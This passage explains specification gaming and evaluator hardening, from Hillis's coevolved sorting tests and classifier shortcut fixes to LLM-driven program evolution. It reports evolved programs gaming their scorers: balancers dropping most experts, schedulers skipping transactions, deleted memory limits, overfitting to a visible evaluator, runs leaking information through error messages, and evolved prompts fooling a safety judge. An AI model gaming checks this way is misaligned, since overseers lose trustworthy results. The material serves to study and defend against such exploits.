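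A sorting network can be checked completely, because one that sorts every list of 0s and 1s provably sorts every list of numbers. For a network with 16 positions, this takes 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 tests, which was a lot to run on every candidate in 1990. Testing a random sample takes less computing but misses rare mistakes. A network that fails on only ten of the 65,536 lists has a 98.5 per cent chance of passing 100 random tests.

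Hillis therefore evolved the tests as well. He called this second population parasites. Each parasite was a small group of lists to sort, and it scored well when the networks tested on it failed to sort them. If many networks had the same weakness, tests that exposed it became more common, which gave networks without it an advantage.

| Method | Comparisons in the best network for 16 numbers |
|---|---|
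| Evolution without evolving tests | 65 |
| Evolution with evolving tests | 61 |
| Best network known at the time, designed by a person in 1969 | 60 |

These are the best networks found, not averages, so they don't show the typical benefit. Hillis also gave every network the same opening comparisons as most of the best known networks. Even so, saving four comparisons is substantial when the record is 60.

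The method requires the search to maintain a second population, made up of tests. If the tests become so hard that every candidate fails, all the scores are equal and selection cannot favour better candidates. The two populations can also cycle, with candidates fixing today's weakness while losing an ability that the tests no longer check. Keeping a store of old tests helps prevent this cycling.

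Evolving the tests also changes only the inputs, so it can't fix a flawed rule for checking the outputs. An evolved test would have given GenProg's sorting program a harder list to sort, but the program would still have passed by returning an empty list.

### Breaking the link between cue and class

Shortcuts in classifiers usually come from the training pictures. In the cow and camel example, the background rule beat the shape rule by 95 per cent to 90. One remedy is to give more weight to the 50 pictures with unusual backgrounds. If each of those counts ten times and each of the other 950 counts about 0.53 times, the four groups of pictures (each animal on each background) have equal total weight.

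The background rule now scores 50 per cent, and the shape rule still scores 90. Under roulette-wheel selection, the ratio of shape rules to background rules grows 1.8-fold each generation. If the two start in equal numbers, shape rules outnumber background rules by ten to one after about four generations.

Another remedy is to alter the backgrounds. Suppose the experimenters paste a share *f* of the animals onto backgrounds chosen at random, which match half the time. The background rule's score falls to

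$$0.95-0.45f,$$

which drops below 90 per cent once *f* exceeds one ninth. Removing the incentive to use the background when the animal is unclear takes more. The shape rule is right about 80 per cent of those pictures, so the experimenters would have to change more than a third of the backgrounds. Pasting has a risk of its own, because a network may learn to recognise the cut edges.

Reweighting is harder with neural networks because they can memorise the rare pictures. Once a network has memorised all 50, giving them extra weight has little effect. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, who made the Waterbirds pictures, trained networks to reduce the average error in whichever group had the highest. They found this worked well only if they also limited how closely the network could fit the training pictures.

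In 2021 Evan Liu and colleagues compared this approach, called group DRO, with their own method, Just Train Twice. It trains one network in the usual way, then a second with extra weight on the pictures the first got wrong. Many of those pictures show birds on unusual backgrounds, so the method doesn't require background labels for the training pictures.

| Training method | Average accuracy on Waterbirds | Accuracy on the worst group |
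|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Both methods lowered the average by about four points because the usual backgrounds help on most of the pictures. Just Train Twice needs no background labels for training, but the researchers used some to choose its settings.

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found a method that needs less computation in 2022. They trained a network in the usual way, then retrained only its last layer on a small, balanced set of pictures. The retrained network was 92.9 per cent accurate on the worst group. The network must therefore have already learned to detect the birds, and its last layer had given too much weight to the scenery.

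These results come from a puzzle with one known cue. In 2023 Zhiheng Li and colleagues tested pictures that contained several cues and found that methods for reducing reliance on one often increased reliance on another. Balancing the backgrounds doesn't stop a model from relying on a watermark, and people can only balance cues they have noticed. The 35 vision models that Bersch and colleagues tested in 2026 all did worse on unrelated backgrounds, so the problem remains outside the benchmarks too.

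### Hardening the evaluator

When a candidate is a program, it may be able to change what the evaluator measures. The first defence is to check that the output meets the basic requirements of the task. Cheng and colleagues learned this from a load balancer for a language model. The model is made of many parts, called experts, and only a few of them process any one piece of text. The experts run on many chips, and the balancer decides where to put copies of each expert so that no chip is overloaded.

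Half of the score was for balance and half was for speed. Balance was the average load on a chip divided by the largest load. One evolved balancer scored very well on balance by giving 97 per cent of the experts zero weight. In a model with 200 experts, that would leave six to share out, which is easy to do evenly but leaves most of the model unused. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert. Their best balancer matched the balance of a company's private version and took 1.51 milliseconds instead of 19.5.

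Published benchmarks often don't check that a program has done the whole task, though the need for such a check seems obvious afterwards. Oved and colleagues found that three of their five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) reports the same fault in a scheduling benchmark, where the top program ran only one of the 100 transactions in each workload and scored about four times the previous best. The winning program from another system took a less obvious shortcut, completing two workloads but dropping about 45 transactions from the third.

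Only two of 40 runs found the extreme version. At that rate, an experimenter who made three runs would have a 14 per cent chance of seeing it, compared with 87 per cent for 40 runs. Repeated runs are a reasonable way to test an evaluator before trusting its results, although they take a lot of computing time and someone still has to examine the winning solutions.

**Exact arithmetic** closes the small loopholes that rounding tolerances create. One common test problem is to place 26 circles without overlap in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached about 2.6358, and later programs have reached 2.63599. If a checker ignores overlaps of up to 0.00002 to allow for rounding, every radius can grow by 0.00001. That adds 0.00026 to the total, which is more than the difference between those two results. Calculating with exact fractions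 removes the need for a tolerance, but it is slower and doesn't suit measurements from the physical world.

A formal proof can cover cases that no list of tests could. AlphaProof produced one for one of AlphaEvolve's Kakeya constructions, but Georgiev and colleagues caution that this was possible only because the proof was simple enough and Lean's library already contained the necessary steps. A proof guarantees only the statement that people wrote down. If they left out the condition that every expert needs a copy, a proof of perfect balance would not rule out a solution that leaves some experts out.

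Evaluators can also **set important values at run time**, after the candidate has finished changing its own code. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, did this in a contest to train a small language model to a required level of error as fast as possible. A program could change any part of the training code, but the evaluator then restored the official training data, test data and error formula, so a program couldn't win by redefining the error as zero. The best of about 900 programs took 172.7 seconds, compared with the record of 175.2. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the formula also rules out real improvements to how the error is calculated.

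A stricter measure is to let the language model edit only part of the program. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite the whole file. In one task, it deleted the variable that held a chip's memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In another, it left out some of the data it was supposed to send, which cut the cost by 90 per cent. They recommend letting the model make only small edits, and only within a marked section.

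Limiting edits to a marked section of code works only if the software enforces the limit. Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve, one of the systems Cheng and colleagues tested, and found that it didn't stop small edits from changing code outside the marked section. Its standard prompt didn't mention the markers. Their search found two exploits, and both depended on an output rule that the evaluator didn't check. Edit limits are therefore a poor substitute for checking the output.

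Hiding the evaluator also removes some opportunities for shortcuts. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a noise-removal program that had access to its evaluator. It recognised the five kinds of signal used in the test and had separate settings for each, tuned to the evaluator's fixed random numbers. Its score fell from 0.809 on the original test to 0.688 under new conditions. A program from a system with a protected evaluator scored 0.719 on the original test and 0.730 under the new conditions. The two programs came from different systems, so hiding the evaluator may not explain the whole difference.

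Access doesn't always lead to an exploit. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of 90 runs in which 120 of 131 failed evaluations revealed the location of the evaluator's file in an error message. No program used it. However, two runs deliberately caused errors to send themselves information in the error messages. They didn't extract any hidden test data, but the messages could have carried it.

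### A second agent that reads the code

Output checks can only look for faults that somebody has anticipated. A person who reads a winning program may notice others, but a search can produce more programs than people have time to read. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* tests a system in which a second language model reads each program after scoring and checks whether it really solves the problem. A program that fails this check can't become a parent.

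The task was again to pack 26 circles. The inspector rejected 7.8 per cent of the programs written by a stronger model in one set-up and 16.6 per cent in another, but none of those written by a cheaper model. Without an inspector, the stronger model's programs reached scores above 10 billion. The difference between the models fits the idea that some exploits require skill, but with only two models and two runs of each set-up, it is limited evidence that stronger models produce more exploits.

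No genuine packing could come close to that. The circles' areas can't add up to more than the area of the square, which means that the sum of 26 radii can't exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}}\approx 2.88.$$

The researchers discarded every score above 3 from the runs without an inspector. The best remaining score was 2.63599, the same as the best score with an inspector, so on this task a one-line rule did as well as the inspector, at least for the final score. Inspection also used part of the budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. But the rule would miss an exploit that scored 2.7, and many problems have no known upper limit.

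The study reports how many programs the inspector rejected but not how often it was wrong, so the true rate of exploits could be higher or lower. Even a small error rate can matter. Suppose 80 of 1,000 programs contain an exploit, and an inspector catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly rejecting 2 per cent of the others. It accepts about 910 programs, of which eight, or fewer than 1 per cent, contain an exploit. But if exploits score higher than legitimate solutions, those eight will rank above all the other accepted programs.

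Selection makes exploits harder to catch. The ones an inspector misses have descendants, which inherit whatever the inspector failed to notice, so an inspector that catches 90 per cent of exploits in the first generation may catch far fewer later. For example, Dharna and colleagues describe a system that evolved prompts to make a language model produce unsafe answers, while a second model scored how unsafe each answer was. The search found prompts so unusual that they confused both models, and the second began to label safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced it with a judge that compared two answers instead of scoring one, and this judge was harder to fool.

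Experimenters could measure an inspector's errors by planting known exploits among legitimate programs and having people check a sample of its decisions. An inspector that caught all of 300 planted exploits would probably miss fewer than 1 per cent of similar exploits. The test wouldn't measure how well it catches kinds of exploit that nobody had thought to plant.

### What the constraints cost

Many of these measures work by excluding possible solutions, some of which may be good. In *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley point out that circuit designers already accept this loss, since the rules that keep their work manageable waste much of what the components can do. Evolution appeals to them because it can search outside those limits. If Thompson had required a clock, his circuit would have been easier to trust, but he wouldn't have discovered that 32 cells could tell the tones apart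 without one. A rule that a walking robot must keep at least one foot on the ground would have excluded the robot that walked on its elbows.

A constraint is less likely to rule out good solutions if it describes the result people want rather than the way to get it. Requiring a copy of every expert excludes no acceptable load balancer, because a balancer that leaves experts out hasn't done the job. The same is true of requiring a scheduler to run every transaction. But fixing the error formula or forbidding changes to most of a program might rule out a better solution that needs those changes. As a compromise, Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with small edits and allowing complete rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

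Varying the conditions falls somewhere in between. A ten-chip test allows any design, however strange, that works on all ten chips. That requirement is sensible for a circuit that a company plans to sell, but it could rule out the best available solution for a circuit that will only ever run on one chip at a steady temperature.
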